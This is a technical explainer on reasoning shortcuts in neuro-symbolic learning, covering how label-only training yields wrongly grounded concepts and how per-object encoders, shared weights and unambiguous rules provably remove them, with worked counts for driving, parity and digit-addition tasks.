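# Per-object encoders and disentanglement as remedies for wrongly grounded concepts in neuro-symbolic learning

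## How correct labels can come from wrong concepts

Neuro-symbolic AI combines neural networks, which learn from examples, with explicit knowledge written as logical or arithmetic rules. Much of the work in this field concerns the neuro-symbolic predictor, a model that consists of a concept extractor and a rule. The concept extractor is a neural network that takes a raw input, such as a photograph, and predicts concepts, which are discrete properties that a person could name. Examples are the value of a handwritten digit and the presence of a red light. The rule then computes a label from the concepts. In the field's standard exercise, the input is a pair of handwritten digits from the MNIST image collection and the rule is addition, so images of a 4 and a 5 should produce the concepts 4 and 5, and then the label 9.

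Developers build models this way for the sake of the concepts. A user can inspect them to see why the model produced a label, an engineer can reuse the extractor in a task with a different rule, and a verifier can try to prove that a vehicle always stops for pedestrians. All of this assumes that the output named "pedestrian" tracks pedestrians. But annotating concepts is expensive, and developers usually train the whole model on inputs and labels only. The model can then predict the labels correctly and follow the rule exactly while its concepts mean the wrong thing. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut, and *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) surveys the problem.

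### Training on labels alone

Studies of shortcuts often use the same few systems. DeepProbLog, a programming language that combines neural networks with probabilistic logic, computes a label's probability by summing the probabilities of all concept vectors (complete assignments of values to the concepts) from which the rule derives that label. The semantic loss is a training penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the total probability the network assigns to concept vectors compatible with the correct label. Logic Tensor Networks use fuzzy logic, in which statements have degrees of truth between 0 and 1, and train the extractor to increase the degree to which its concepts and the correct label satisfy the rule.

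DeepProbLog can learn correct labels from wrong concepts because its loss depends only on the probability of the correct label. Suppose a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and may go otherwise. For some image, the extractor outputs a probability of 0.9 for a red light and 0.2 for a pedestrian. The label "go" requires that neither is present, which has probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so "stop" has probability 0.92. If "stop" is correct, training pushes the 0.92 towards 1, and raising the red-light output to 1 is enough to get it there. The loss would be the same if the image showed a pedestrian crossing at a green light.

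The three systems treat uncertain concepts differently, but their rule computations all agree with ordinary logic when the extractor puts all its probability on a single concept vector. Marconato and colleagues therefore conclude that all three admit the same deterministic shortcuts. Switching from one system to another does not remove these shortcuts.

### Twenty-seven maps for one driving rule

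The concept map is a function from the true concepts in an image to the concepts the extractor predicts. For each combination of true concept values, it gives the extractor's average prediction over all images with those values. A concept map is deterministic if it sends each true combination to one predicted combination with certainty. The intended map is the identity, which maps pedestrians to pedestrians and red lights to red lights. A concept map is label-consistent if applying the rule to the predicted concepts gives the correct label for every combination in the training data. A reasoning shortcut is any label-consistent map other than the identity.

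Suppose the training data for the driving rule contain all four combinations of pedestrian and red light. The last two columns of the table show two of the possible shortcuts.

| The image shows | Correct label | Predictions that yield this label | Shortcut: swapped concepts | Shortcut: only red lights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | go | neither | neither | neither |
| pedestrian only | stop | pedestrian, red light, or both | red light only | red light only |
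| red light only | stop | pedestrian, red light, or both | pedestrian only | red light only |
| both | stop | pedestrian, red light, or both | both | red light only |

For an empty road, only one extractor output gives the correct label. For each of the other three rows, three outputs do, and the output for one row doesn't restrict the others, so the number of label-consistent maps is 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. One is the identity, and the other 26 are shortcuts. Six of the 27, including the identity, rearrange the three "stop" combinations among themselves, while the other 21 merge at least two of them and so lose information about the scene. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Teso and Passerini, 2023) gives the general formula for exhaustive data and an extractor that can learn any map. Each label produced by n concept vectors contributes a factor of nⁿ, and the total is the product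 of these factors. The total is 1 only if the rule assigns a different label to every concept vector.

As long as the car keeps its original rule, none of the 26 shortcuts causes a wrong decision on these combinations. Marconato and colleagues likewise write in their 2026 overview that shortcuts are not an issue when accurate, rule-abiding labels are the only goal. But shortcuts can cause wrong decisions when someone reuses the concepts with a different rule. In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) imagine moving the trained extractor into an autonomous ambulance, whose rule allows it to ignore red lights in an emergency. When a pedestrian steps into the road, the extractor outputs a red light and no pedestrian, so the ambulance drives on, even though both vehicles' rules are correct and the extractor never caused a wrong decision in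 the car.

The same error makes the concepts unreliable for explanation and verification. When the car stops for a pedestrian, the explanation given would be a red light that is not there. A formal proof that the car stops whenever "pedestrian" is true would apply to whatever the extractor labels "pedestrian", so it would guarantee little about how the car behaves around people on the road.

Training need not end in a shortcut, since the intended map fits the labels equally well, but experiments suggest that it often does. Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog on BDD-OIA, a collection of real driving scenes with 21 binary concepts and four possible actions. They measured quality by the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, on a scale up to 100. With label supervision alone, the model scored 71.4 on the actions and 39.4 on the concepts. Adding concept annotations to the training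 raised the concept score to 60.5, so the network could learn much better concepts than it had from the labels alone. The action score fell slightly, to 68.2, so a developer who looked only at the actions would have preferred the model with the worse concepts.

### Counting the label-consistent maps

The hand calculation for the driving rule is a special case of a formula from the same 2023 analysis by Marconato and colleagues:

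N = Σ over α in A of 1[ β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in supp(G) ]

Here A is the family of deterministic concept maps that the extractor can learn, α is one of these maps, β is the rule, and supp(G) is the support, the set of combinations of true concept values that occur in the training data. The bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. N is therefore the number of learnable maps that, when followed by the rule, give the right label for every combination in the support. N always includes the identity map, which is the correct one, so a task has N − 1 deterministic shortcuts.

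The formula rests on two main assumptions. First, the input must determine the true concepts, so that a good enough extractor could recover them from the image. A pedestrian hidden entirely behind a van would violate this. Second, each concept vector must have exactly one correct label, as in addition. A traffic rule that left the driver free to stop or go would violate this. The analysis also assumes that the rule is correct, that the model's vocabulary of concepts matches the true one, and that training reaches the exact optimum with unlimited data, so the formula does not include errors from small samples or unfinished training.

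Four quantities control N, and the driving rule shows the effect of each.

The rule determines how many concept vectors share a label. If the car had to output a different signal for each of the four combinations, every row of the table would have a single correct prediction and N would drop from 27 to 1.

The condition applies only to rows in the support. If the data contain no images with both a pedestrian and a red light, the last row can be mapped to any of the four predictions, which raises N to 1 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 36. Three of the resulting shortcuts match the identity on all the data and are wrong only on the missing combination. Collecting more data can therefore help, but only up to a point, because N is still 27 when no combination is missing.

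The training objective can impose conditions beyond correct labels, for example by requiring a second network to reconstruct the image from the predicted concepts. This penalises maps that merge different scenes. With ideal reconstruction, only the six rearrangements remain. They include the swap of pedestrians and red lights, because a decoder can learn to draw a pedestrian wherever the extractor reports a red light. Marconato and colleagues found the same limit in a small experiment on the parity of three bits, where each of the two labels corresponds to four concept vectors. There are 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 maps consistent with the labels, and perfect reconstruction leaves 4! × 4! = 576. The networks they trained learned a shortcut both with and without the reconstruction term.

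The last quantity, A, is the family of maps the extractor can learn, which depends on its architecture. The other three quantities determine which of these maps pass the test. With two binary concepts, an unrestricted extractor can learn 4⁴ = 256 deterministic maps, of which 27 pass under the driving rule. With three binary concepts, there are 8⁸, or about 16.8 million, possible maps. This growth makes it attractive to restrict the architecture, because limiting what the network can compute removes shortcuts without new annotations or changes to the rule. Such a restriction is much easier to apply to digits in separate images than to the driving scene, where pedestrians and traffic lights share one picture and the network must first find them.

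### Mixtures of maps

The formula counts only deterministic maps, but neural networks output probabilities. For every image that calls for stopping, an extractor could predict a red light with certainty and a pedestrian with probability one half. This is an even mixture of two deterministic shortcuts, one that predicts only a red light and one that predicts both. DeepProbLog gives "stop" a probability of 1 either way, so the mixture fits the labels perfectly. A task with two label-consistent maps has infinitely many such mixtures in principle, although a given network may not be able to represent all of them.

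For DeepProbLog, removing every deterministic shortcut also removes the mixtures. DeepProbLog computes a label's probability by summing over concept vectors, so the correct label can reach probability 1 only if every concept vector with nonzero probability leads to that label. Choosing any one of the mixture's concept vectors for each true combination therefore gives a deterministic map that also gets every label right. If the identity is the only such map, the mixture must be the identity too.

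In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) generalize the property behind this argument into a condition called extremality. It requires that when probability is split in any proportion between two concept vectors that lead to different labels, the highest label probability is lower than the highest one obtained from the two vectors separately. In digit addition, an even split between the pairs (0, 1) and (0, 2) gives the sums 1 and 2 a probability of one half each, whereas either pair alone gives its sum a probability of 1. If extremality and the two assumptions of the count hold, a task without deterministic shortcuts has no shortcuts of any kind, and every extractor that perfectly fits the label distribution recovers the true concepts on the training distribution. Bortolotti and colleagues prove that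 DeepProbLog and the semantic loss satisfy the condition, and the 2026 overview by Marconato and colleagues extends this result to Logic Tensor Networks with the usual families of fuzzy operators.

Other ways of mapping concepts to labels can violate extremality. A concept bottleneck model typically learns a linear layer that scores each label, then converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. Suppose one concept vector gives three labels the scores 5, −5 and 4, and another gives them −5, 5 and 4. Alone, the first vector gives the first label a probability of 0.73, and the second vector gives the second label the same probability. An even mixture of the two averages the scores to 0, 0 and 4, which gives the third label a probability of 0.96, although neither vector favours it. A network with such a layer could therefore fit a label by mixing two concept vectors that don't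 yield that label alone, and a count of deterministic maps would not include this solution. How much this matters in a trained model is less clear. Bortolotti and colleagues trained a concept bottleneck on digit addition and found that extremality held for 95% of the pairs of concept vectors with different labels. In the remaining 5%, the mixture exceeded the limit by at most 0.0014.

The count's second assumption also matters here. In a short paper, Marconato and colleagues described all optimal solutions as mixtures of deterministic ones. Their longer analysis, published the same year, limits this claim to rules that give each concept vector a single label. When a rule allows more than one label for a concept vector, even DeepProbLog can have probabilistic optima that are not mixtures of deterministic maps, and removing the deterministic shortcuts gives no control over these optima.

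## Giving each concept only its own object: factorized extractors

Developers can restrict the maps an extractor can learn by controlling what the network receives. In digit addition, they can split the input into its two images and predict each digit from its own image alone. Isolation means feeding a network only the pixels of one object. It produces a factorized extractor, in which each predicted concept depends only on its own true concept. For some rules, including addition, this removes every label-consistent map except the identity.

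### Why isolation splits the concept map

Suppose an input consists of k patches, one per object. Patch j shows an object with true concept gⱼ, such as the digit 4, in some style sⱼ, such as thick, slanted strokes. Network j receives only patch j and predicts concept j. The k networks may have different weights; sharing one set of weights is a further restriction.

Compare the inputs that show a 4 and a 5 with the inputs that show a 4 and an 8. In both groups the left patch is a 4, in the same range of styles, because the right digit has no influence on how the left patch looks. The left network receives only this patch, so it gives the same outputs for both groups, and its reading of a 4 can't vary with the digit next to it. The same reasoning applies to every value of every object. A deterministic concept map α must therefore have the form

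α(g₁, …, g_k) = (α₁(g₁), …, α_k(g_k))

where αⱼ is a small map from the true values of object j to its predicted values. The identity has this form too, so isolation never removes the correct map.

The argument holds only if each patch depends only on its own concept and style. A stroke of the right digit that crosses into the left crop would break this condition, and so would a red traffic light that tints a pedestrian's crop at night. A patch's style must also be unrelated to the other objects' concepts. If people drew the left digit with a thicker pen whenever the right digit was odd, the left network could infer whether the right digit was odd without receiving its pixels.

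Networks that output probabilities need one more condition, which is that the styles of different patches are independent of each other. The average prediction for each combination of true concepts is then a product:

p(c₁, …, c_k | g₁, …, g_k) = p₁(c₁ | g₁) × … × p_k(c_k | g_k)

Marconato and colleagues call this property disentanglement in their 2023 analysis. With it, the earlier argument about mixtures still applies, because choosing one possible prediction for each value of each object gives a factorized map. So if the identity is the only factorized map consistent with the labels, a DeepProbLog model that fits the labels perfectly must predict the true concepts with certainty.

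### Counting the factorized maps

With k objects and m possible values for each, there are mᵏ combinations of true values. An unrestricted extractor can map each of them to any of the mᵏ predicted combinations, which gives (mᵏ)^(mᵏ) deterministic maps. A factorized extractor maps each object's m values to m values separately, so there are mᵐ possible maps per object and m^(mk) in total. For two digits, this restriction reduces the number of maps from 100¹⁰⁰ = 10²⁰⁰ to 10²⁰. For three digits, it reduces the number from 10³⁰⁰⁰ to 10³⁰.

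A smaller family contains fewer shortcuts only if some of the removed maps were label-consistent. Under the driving rule from the previous section, a car must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. If a camera system could supply one crop for the pedestrian concept and another for the red-light concept, the number of possible maps would fall from 256 to 16. On an empty road the car may go, so both networks must output "absent" when their object is absent. When only a pedestrian is present, the red-light network still outputs "absent", so the label "stop" forces the pedestrian network to output "present". The case with only a red light fixes the red-light network in the same way. This eliminates all 26 shortcuts and leaves only the identity map.

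This derivation never uses the scenes with both a pedestrian and a red light, so they could be missing from the data, but the scenes with only a pedestrian are essential. If pedestrians appear in the training data only when the light is red, the red-light network alone can produce every "stop", and the labels don't constrain what the pedestrian network outputs when a pedestrian is present. Two factorized maps then fit the data, compared with 36 maps for an unrestricted extractor. One of the two is the identity, and the other always outputs "no pedestrian".

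### Adding two digits

For digit addition, suppose the training data contain all 100 ordered pairs of digits. Let N(s) be the number of pairs with sum s. It rises from 1 pair for the sum 0 to 10 pairs for the sum 9, then falls back to 1 pair for the sum 18. In the count for an unrestricted extractor, each sum contributes a factor of N(s)^N(s). Marconato and colleagues give the product as

(1¹ × 2² × … × 9⁹)² × 10¹⁰

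which is about 4.7 × 10⁷⁸.

With isolation, the left network has a map α and the right network has a map β. Both take the digits 0 to 9 to the digits 0 to 9. The labels require

α(a) + β(b) = a + b for all digits a and b

and therefore α(a) − a = b − β(b). The left side of this second equation doesn't change with b, and the right side doesn't change with a, so both sides equal a constant t. The only candidates are α(a) = a + t and β(b) = b − t, which means that one network reads every digit too high by some amount and the other reads every digit too low by the same amount. But α(0) = t can't be negative, and α(9) = 9 + t can't exceed 9. Hence t = 0, and of the 10²⁰ factorized maps only the identity gives correct sums. This derivation allows the two networks to have different weights.

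The shortcuts that isolation removes here fall into two families. The first consists of swaps between objects, in which the left concept takes the value of the right digit and the right concept takes the value of the left one. The sum stays the same because addition is commutative. In their 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues give the example of a programmer writing a logic program for addition, who would naturally create ten predicates for the left digit and ten for the right and expect the trained model to use them that way. But nothing in the training stops the model from using the first ten for the right digit. With isolation, the left network never receives the right image, so it can't classify the digit in it.

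In the second family of codes, the predicted concept for one object also depends on another object. For example, an extractor could add the two digits and put as much of the sum as possible into the left concept. It would read a 3 and a 4 as 7 and 0, and a 3 and a 6 as 9 and 0. The same image of a 3 yields a 7 in one input and a 9 in the other, which a network given only that image can't do. The driving shortcut that reports only red lights also belongs to this family, because its red-light concept responds to pedestrians too.

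Codes of the second kind far outnumber swaps. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024) present rsbench, a collection of tasks and tools for studying shortcuts. They write that if the training data cover all sums from 0 to 18, addition has only shortcuts due to commutativity, and that processing the digits separately avoids these. This leaves out codes of the second kind, so it understates the problem for a network that receives both digits. The data contain 90 pairs of unequal digits, and an extractor could return each of them in either order, which gives 2⁹⁰, or about 10²⁷, maps (derived), out of 4.7 × 10⁷⁸ label-consistent maps.

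Covering all sums isn't enough for separate networks either. Pairs without a 4 or a 5 can produce every sum from 0 to 18. If the only pair with either digit is a 4 on the left and a 5 on the right, its label requires only that the two predictions add up to 9, so the networks can classify the digits as 5 and 4, or as 0 and 9. On the other hand, the 19 pairs that contain at least one 0 are sufficient, even though they reach only the sums 0 to 9. The pair of two zeros forces both networks to classify a 0 correctly, and each remaining pair then determines the prediction for its other digit. The range of sums is therefore a poor guide to whether the training pairs are sufficient, because that depends on which digits appear together.

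### What remains for the parity of three bits

Even when an extractor predicts each concept only from its own object, it can still fit the labels with wrong concepts. Suppose the input is three images, each showing a 0 or a 1, and the label is their parity (1 if the number of ones is odd, 0 if it is even). An unrestricted extractor has 65,536 maps that fit the labels. A factorized extractor has only 4³ = 64 maps in total, because for each bit it can keep the bit, flip it, always output 0 or always output 1. Four of these 64 fit the labels, namely the correct map and the three that flip exactly two bits.

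A network that outputs a constant cannot fit the labels, because changing its true bit alone changes the correct label but not the predicted parity. Each network must therefore either keep or flip its bit. Flipping one bit reverses the parity, and flipping a second restores it, so the only label-consistent maps are the identity and the three maps that flip exactly two bits. This reduces the count from 65,536 to 4 (derived). On every input, each of the three shortcuts gets one bit right and the other two wrong. With k bits, 2^(k−1) maps remain, because any even number of flips preserves the parity.

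Bortolotti and colleagues trained DeepProbLog on a four-bit task of this kind, with a separate set of weights for each digit image. Over five runs, the model correctly predicted an average of 99% of the labels but only 51% of the concepts, with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. They conclude that training favours neither the identity nor the shortcut.

With all sixteen combinations in the data, eight factorized maps fit the labels: the identity, six that flip two bits, and one that flips all four (derived). Most of the five runs probably flipped two bits and read the other two correctly. Runs that read either every bit correctly or every bit wrongly could also average about 50%, but their accuracies would be near 0% or 100%, so the standard deviation would be much larger.

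An earlier experiment by Marconato and colleagues looks more favourable to disentanglement. For each of three methods, they trained models on three-bit parity and on full digit addition until 30 had reached a likelihood of at least 0.95. The table shows the percentage of these models that had learned a shortcut.

| Method | Parity, ordinary extractor | Addition, ordinary extractor | Both tasks, disentangled extractor |
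|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 100% | 96.7% | 0% |
| Semantic loss | 100% | 82.9% | 0% |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Factorization alone explains the zero for addition but not the zero for parity, where it leaves three shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues suggest implementing disentanglement by predicting every concept with the same network, and their parity calculation uses a single map for all three bits. Their parity result therefore depends on sharing weights as well as on separating the objects.

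### Why independent outputs are not enough

Many extractors look factorized without being so. A typical design processes the whole image with one network and then branches into separate output layers, or heads, one per concept. Each head produces probabilities for its own concept, and the model multiplies them:

p(c₁, …, c_k | x) = p(c₁ | x) × … × p(c_k | x)

This is conditional independence. It resembles the earlier product, but every factor here depends on the whole input x, whereas in a factorized extractor the factor for concept j depends only on the true concept gⱼ. With only conditional independence, the head named "left digit" receives information from both images, so it can output the right digit or the sum of the two digits.

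Conditional independence doesn't rule out any deterministic map. An extractor can output the pair (7, 0) with certainty by giving probability 1 to a 7 in the first head and probability 1 to a 0 in the second. Every other certain output factorizes the same way, so all 10²⁰⁰ maps for two digits remain available, including the 4.7 × 10⁷⁸ that give correct sums. Replacing the heads with separate networks makes no difference if each network still receives both digits. The ordinary DeepProbLog models in the table already predicted their concepts independently, and nearly all of them learned shortcuts.

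Independence does rule out some of the mixtures, as Marconato and colleagues point out. In the driving task, an extractor with independent outputs cannot divide its probability equally between "pedestrian only" and "red light only". It would have to give each concept a probability of one half, which also gives an empty road a probability of one quarter. The probability of "stop" then falls to 0.75, and the model no longer fits the label. Independence thus limits how a model can express uncertainty between shortcuts, but it does not remove the shortcuts, because each of the two predictions still fits the label perfectly when the extractor makes it with certainty.

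### Two meanings of "disentangled"

Marconato and colleagues call an extractor disentangled if each predicted concept depends only on its own true concept. An extractor that swaps the left and right digits is therefore entangled. A looser definition would let each predicted concept depend on any one true concept. The swap would then count as disentangled, since each prediction still describes exactly one digit.

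The looser definition matters for countrss, a program in rsbench that counts label-consistent maps without training a model. Marconato and colleagues had written that the disentangled case has no compact general formula and left the exact count to future work. The program represents a candidate map as a matrix of zeros and ones that links true concept values to predicted ones. It then writes a logical formula requiring the correct label for every combination in the training data, and uses software called a model counter to count the formula's solutions. A second, smaller matrix records which predicted concept depends on which true concept. Bortolotti and colleagues describe an optional constraint under which this matrix has exactly one 1 in every row and column. Each predicted concept then depends on exactly one true concept, and no two depend on the same one, but they can be matched in any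 order.

The published counts confirm that the program allows such permutations. For three bits with all combinations in the data, Bortolotti and colleagues report 6 maps when the label is the conjunction of the bits (1 only if all three are 1) and 24 when it is their parity. Strict factorization reduces these counts to 1 and 4. Three concepts can be ordered in 3! = 6 ways, and both rules ignore the order of the bits, so allowing permutations should multiply the counts by 6, giving 6 and 24.

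The paper's counts for a single training example also agree. There are 6 × 64 = 384 maps that combine a reordering with one small map per bit. One parity example rules out half of them, which leaves the reported 192. For the conjunction, one positive example leaves an eighth of the maps and one negative example leaves seven eighths, matching the reported 48 and 336. The paper calls all of these maps shortcuts, but each total includes the identity.

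| Rule, with all combinations in the data | Unrestricted extractor | One object per concept, in any order | Each concept from its own object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop for a pedestrian or a red light | 27 (derived) | 2 (derived) | 1 (derived) |
| Conjunction of three bits | 823,543 (derived) | 6 | 1 (derived) |
| Parity of three bits | 65,536 | 24 | 4 (derived) |
| Sum of two digits | 4.7 × 10⁷⁸ | 2 (derived) | 1 (derived) |

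The program is less suitable for the unrestricted column. Its main matrix maps each true value of each concept to exactly one predicted value, so it cannot represent a map in which one predicted bit depends on a combination of several true bits. For three bits, the matrix has six columns with six possible positions in each, so there are at most 6⁶ = 46,656 such matrices, fewer than the 65,536 label-consistent maps for parity. The program therefore cannot count every shortcut of an unrestricted extractor, although Bortolotti and colleagues write that it would do so without constraints on the smaller matrix. For a network that receives all objects together, the product formula is safer.

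The choice between the other two columns depends on how the objects reach the network. If a developer cuts the digits from fixed positions, the left network always receives the left digit, and the strict count applies. The same program can compute this count if the user also requires each predicted concept to depend on the true concept with the same index. Bortolotti and colleagues allow reordering for scenes whose objects have no clear order, where a fixed assignment of objects to concepts may not exist.

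## When a shared encoder guarantees correct concepts

For the parity of three bits, isolation leaves three shortcuts, each of which flips two of the bits. All three disappear if the developer also uses a shared encoder, a single network that the system applies to each isolated object separately. As long as the images of a given value look alike in every position, the encoder must treat a 0 in the first image as it treats a 0 in the third. It therefore can't flip only two of the bits. Flipping all three would reverse the parity, so the only remaining mapping is the identity, which leaves every bit unchanged.

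A shared encoder requires objects of the same kind, such as digits. Its deterministic concept maps have the form

α(g₁, …, g_k) = (a(g₁), …, a(g_k))

with the same small map a for every object. If each object has m possible values, there are mᵐ such maps, however many objects the input contains. For digits this gives 10¹⁰ maps, compared with 10²⁰ for two separate networks.

### Inputs that repeat one value

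Wang, Tsamoura and Roth (2023), in *On Learning Latent Models with Multi-Instance Weak Supervision*, found a condition on the rule under which a shared encoder must learn the correct concepts. It concerns only inputs whose objects all have the same value, such as a pair of 4s. A rule is unambiguous if two such inputs with different values always get different labels:

rule(c, …, c) ≠ rule(c′, …, c′) whenever c ≠ c′

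If a shared encoder reads every 4 as a 9, it predicts a sum of 18 instead of 8 for a pair of 4s. Under an unambiguous rule, every consistent misreading of a value produces a wrong label on the input that repeats that value. The m repeated inputs, which for addition are the ten pairs of equal digits, are therefore enough to exclude all deterministic shortcuts of a shared encoder. Two separate networks could fit the same ten pairs with wrong concepts, for example by reading a pair of 1s as 0 and 2.

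Sums and products of digits are unambiguous, because k copies of a digit c have sum k × c and product cᵏ, both of which differ for different digits. Parity is unambiguous only when the number of bits is odd. For example, the exclusive or of two bits is ambiguous, since two 0s and two 1s both give 0. Checking the condition takes only m evaluations of the rule. A rule with fewer labels than concept values never meets the condition, so no yes-or-no question about the ten digits can meet it.

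### From label errors to concept errors

Trained networks rarely get every label right, and they may misread some images of a 4 but not others. Wang and colleagues therefore bound the concept error (the probability of misreading a random object) in terms of the label error (the probability of deriving a wrong label for a random input). They assume each input consists of k objects drawn independently from the same distribution. A simple version of the argument has four steps.

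1. Let E(i, j) be the probability that a random object has the true value i and the encoder reads it as j. There are m(m − 1) possible confusions, and their probabilities add up to the concept error. At least one of them therefore has a probability of at least (concept error) / (m(m − 1)).
2. Because the objects are independent, all k of them suffer this same confusion with probability E(i, j)ᵏ.
3. When that happens, the true values are (i, …, i) and the predictions are (j, …, j). The rule is unambiguous, so the derived label is wrong.
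4. The label error is therefore at least the k-th power of (concept error) / (m(m − 1)). Solving for the concept error gives

concept error ≤ m(m − 1) × (label error)^(1/k)

With ten digits and two objects, the factor in front is 90. A label error of 10⁻⁶ limits the concept error to 0.09, but a label error of 10⁻⁴ limits it only to 0.9, which gives a developer almost no information.

The published proof gives a tighter bound because it uses all the confusions instead of only the most frequent one. The events "all objects are i and the encoder maps them all to j" are mutually exclusive for different pairs (i, j), so their probabilities add up. The power mean inequality then reduces the factor from m(m − 1) to (m(m − 1))^((k−1)/k), which is √90, or about 9.5, for two digits. Even this bound weakens quickly as the number of objects grows. With four digits, a label error of 10⁻⁶ guarantees only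 that the concept error is at most 0.92.

For addition, considering only the cases where the encoder misreads exactly one of the two digits gives a much stronger bound. The sum is always wrong in these cases, so their probability can't exceed the label error. With a concept error of e, that probability is 2e(1 − e). If the label error is 10⁻⁴, then e must be either below about 0.00005 or above about 0.99995, and the general bound excludes the second possibility. Wang and colleagues prove a similar bound, proportional to the label error, for every unambiguous rule that has at least one position where changing the value always changes the label. Multiplication doesn't qualify, because 0 × 1 and 0 × 2 are equal.

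| Label error, two digits | Limit from the most frequent confusion | Limit from all confusions | Limit for addition, from single mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.9 | 0.095 | 0.00005 (derived) |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.09 | 0.0095 | 0.0000005 (derived) |

The k-th root is unavoidable for unambiguous rules in general. If the rule is the conjunction of k bits and every object in the data is a 0, an encoder that independently misreads each image with probability 0.01 gets the label wrong only when it misreads all k images, which has probability 0.01ᵏ. For two bits, a 1% concept error produces a label error of only 0.01% (derived).

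### What independent draws provide

Under the independence assumption, a value with frequency p fills all k positions of an input with probability pᵏ, so every value that appears in the data also appears in a repeated input. Many tasks lack this property. A row of a Sudoku never contains the same digit twice, so a training set of valid rows can't include the inputs the proof relies on. He and Li (2025), in *A Learnability Analysis on Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, criticise the condition on the grounds that repeated inputs are often invalid in practice. The guarantee also does not hold when a data set pairs certain values only with certain others.

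The proof depends just as much on the shared weights. Wang and colleagues describe an addition task in which the left digit is always 1 and the right digit is always 7. Two separate networks could read them as 7 and 1, and the sum would always be correct. For systems with several classifiers, the paper therefore also assumes that every classifier the training could select has an error below some fixed limit R < 1. A small annotated data set can justify this assumption. A shared encoder makes it unnecessary, because an encoder that swapped 1 and 7 would read a pair of 1s as a pair of 7s and get the sum wrong. A shared encoder could still make the swap in this data set, which has no pairs of equal digits, but the data also violate the assumption that both digits come from the same distribution.

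### How much data the guarantee requires

The bound above refers to the label error over the whole distribution, whereas a developer observes only a sample. Wang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a network without label errors on T training inputs has a concept error below ε if

T ≥ C × (m^(2k−2) / εᵏ) × [d × log(6mkd) × log(m^(2k−2) / εᵏ) + log(1/δ)]

Here C is an unspecified constant and d is the Natarajan dimension of the family of classifiers, which measures how flexible the family is. It is the largest number of inputs for which one can choose two different values per input so that the family contains a classifier for every combination of those values. The theorem requires d to be finite and the family to contain a classifier that gets every label right.

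Since C is unspecified, the formula shows how the required sample size grows but doesn't give the size itself. The factor m^(2k−2)/εᵏ dominates this growth. For ten digits and a target concept error of 0.0005, it is 4 × 10⁸ with two objects and 1.6 × 10¹⁹ with four. For sums, the corresponding factor is 1/ε, which is 2,000 with two objects and the same target error. This better rate applies only when the target error is small, and the proof for two digits requires ε to be at most 1/1600.

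Accuracy can be higher in practice than the general formula suggests. In experiments on weighted sums of MNIST digits with known weights, Wang and colleagues report digit accuracy above 98% even with ten digits per input. Because training minimises a smooth loss rather than the number of label errors, the paper also gives a second guarantee for rules that qualify for the proportional bound. This guarantee applies to a version of the semantic loss computed from only the most probable concept vectors.

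### Rules that fail the condition

Wang and colleagues call unambiguity necessary because they require a guarantee that holds under every distribution of values. Suppose a rule gives a pair of 3s and a pair of 5s the same label. If the data contain only images of 3s, an encoder that classifies them all as 5s has a label error of 0 and a concept error of 1, and no amount of such data would correct it.

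A particular data set can still be sufficient when the condition fails. Consider the question "Is the first digit greater than the second?" Every pair of equal digits gets the answer "no", so the rule violates the condition for all values at once. But if the data contain all 100 pairs, the encoder must give a 1 a higher reading than a 0, a 2 a higher reading than a 1, and so on up to 9:

a(0) < a(1) < … < a(9)

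Only ten readings are available, so the map must be the identity (derived). The nine pairs (1, 0), (2, 1), …, (9, 8) are enough to guarantee this for a shared encoder. With separate networks, the left network could output 9 and the right network 0 for all nine pairs.

The condition thus protects against unfavourable distributions of values. If every digit in the data were a 5, for example, every label in the greater-than task would be "no", and any constant encoder would fit the labels. A developer who knows which combinations occur may not need the condition.

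### The contrast with unrestricted extractors

An extractor that can map each input to any concept vector has no similar guarantee, unless each label allows only one concept vector. Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis for Abductive Learning and Neural-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, measure a rule's complexity by the average number of concept vectors that conflict with the correct label. If there are C concept vectors, this average is at most C − 1, which it reaches only in that exceptional case. The paper proves that, below this maximum, an unrestricted family contains extractors with zero label loss and arbitrarily large concept loss. The concept loss is the cross-entropy, which becomes infinite when the network gives the true concept vector zero probability.

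For two digits there are 100 concept vectors. If all pairs are equally frequent, an average of 6.7 vectors fit the correct sum and 93.3 conflict with it (derived). Since 93.3 is below 99, the impossibility result applies. An unrestricted extractor can output a wrong vector with the right sum for 98 of the 100 pairs, all but (0, 0) and (9, 9). A shared encoder can fit the same labels only by mapping every digit to itself.

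Yang and colleagues derive finite bounds under two assumptions about the network's probabilities. One is that the ratio between the highest and lowest probability in any prediction is limited, as label smoothing would encourage. The other is that pretraining on annotated concepts keeps the probability of every wrong concept vector below a threshold. Neither assumption concerns which objects the network receives, so these bounds don't account for the benefit of isolation or shared weights.

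### Exact tests for a given task

When a rule is ambiguous or the objects aren't independent, a developer can search for shortcuts directly. He and Li formulate this search as a constraint satisfaction problem, in which a solver looks for variable values that meet a list of constraints. Each class of images, such as all images of a 4, has one variable, whose value is the concept the encoder assigns to that class. Each training example adds the constraint that the assigned concepts must yield the correct label. He and Li prove that the task is learnable if and only if this problem has exactly one solution.

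The theorem of He and Li covers encoders that give all images of a value the same prediction and give different values different predictions. For digits, this leaves 10! = 3,628,800 possible maps. The theorem also assumes that every possible combination of values occurs with at least some probability κ > 0. The required number of training inputs is then (1/κ) × log(B/ε), where B is the number of possible combinations. For uniformly distributed pairs of digits and ε = 0.01, this is about 920 (derived). The number is so small because the theorem assumes that the network groups images correctly, so each combination only has to appear once in the training data. He and Li suggest that self-supervised pretraining provides this grouping, but pretraining can only encourage it.

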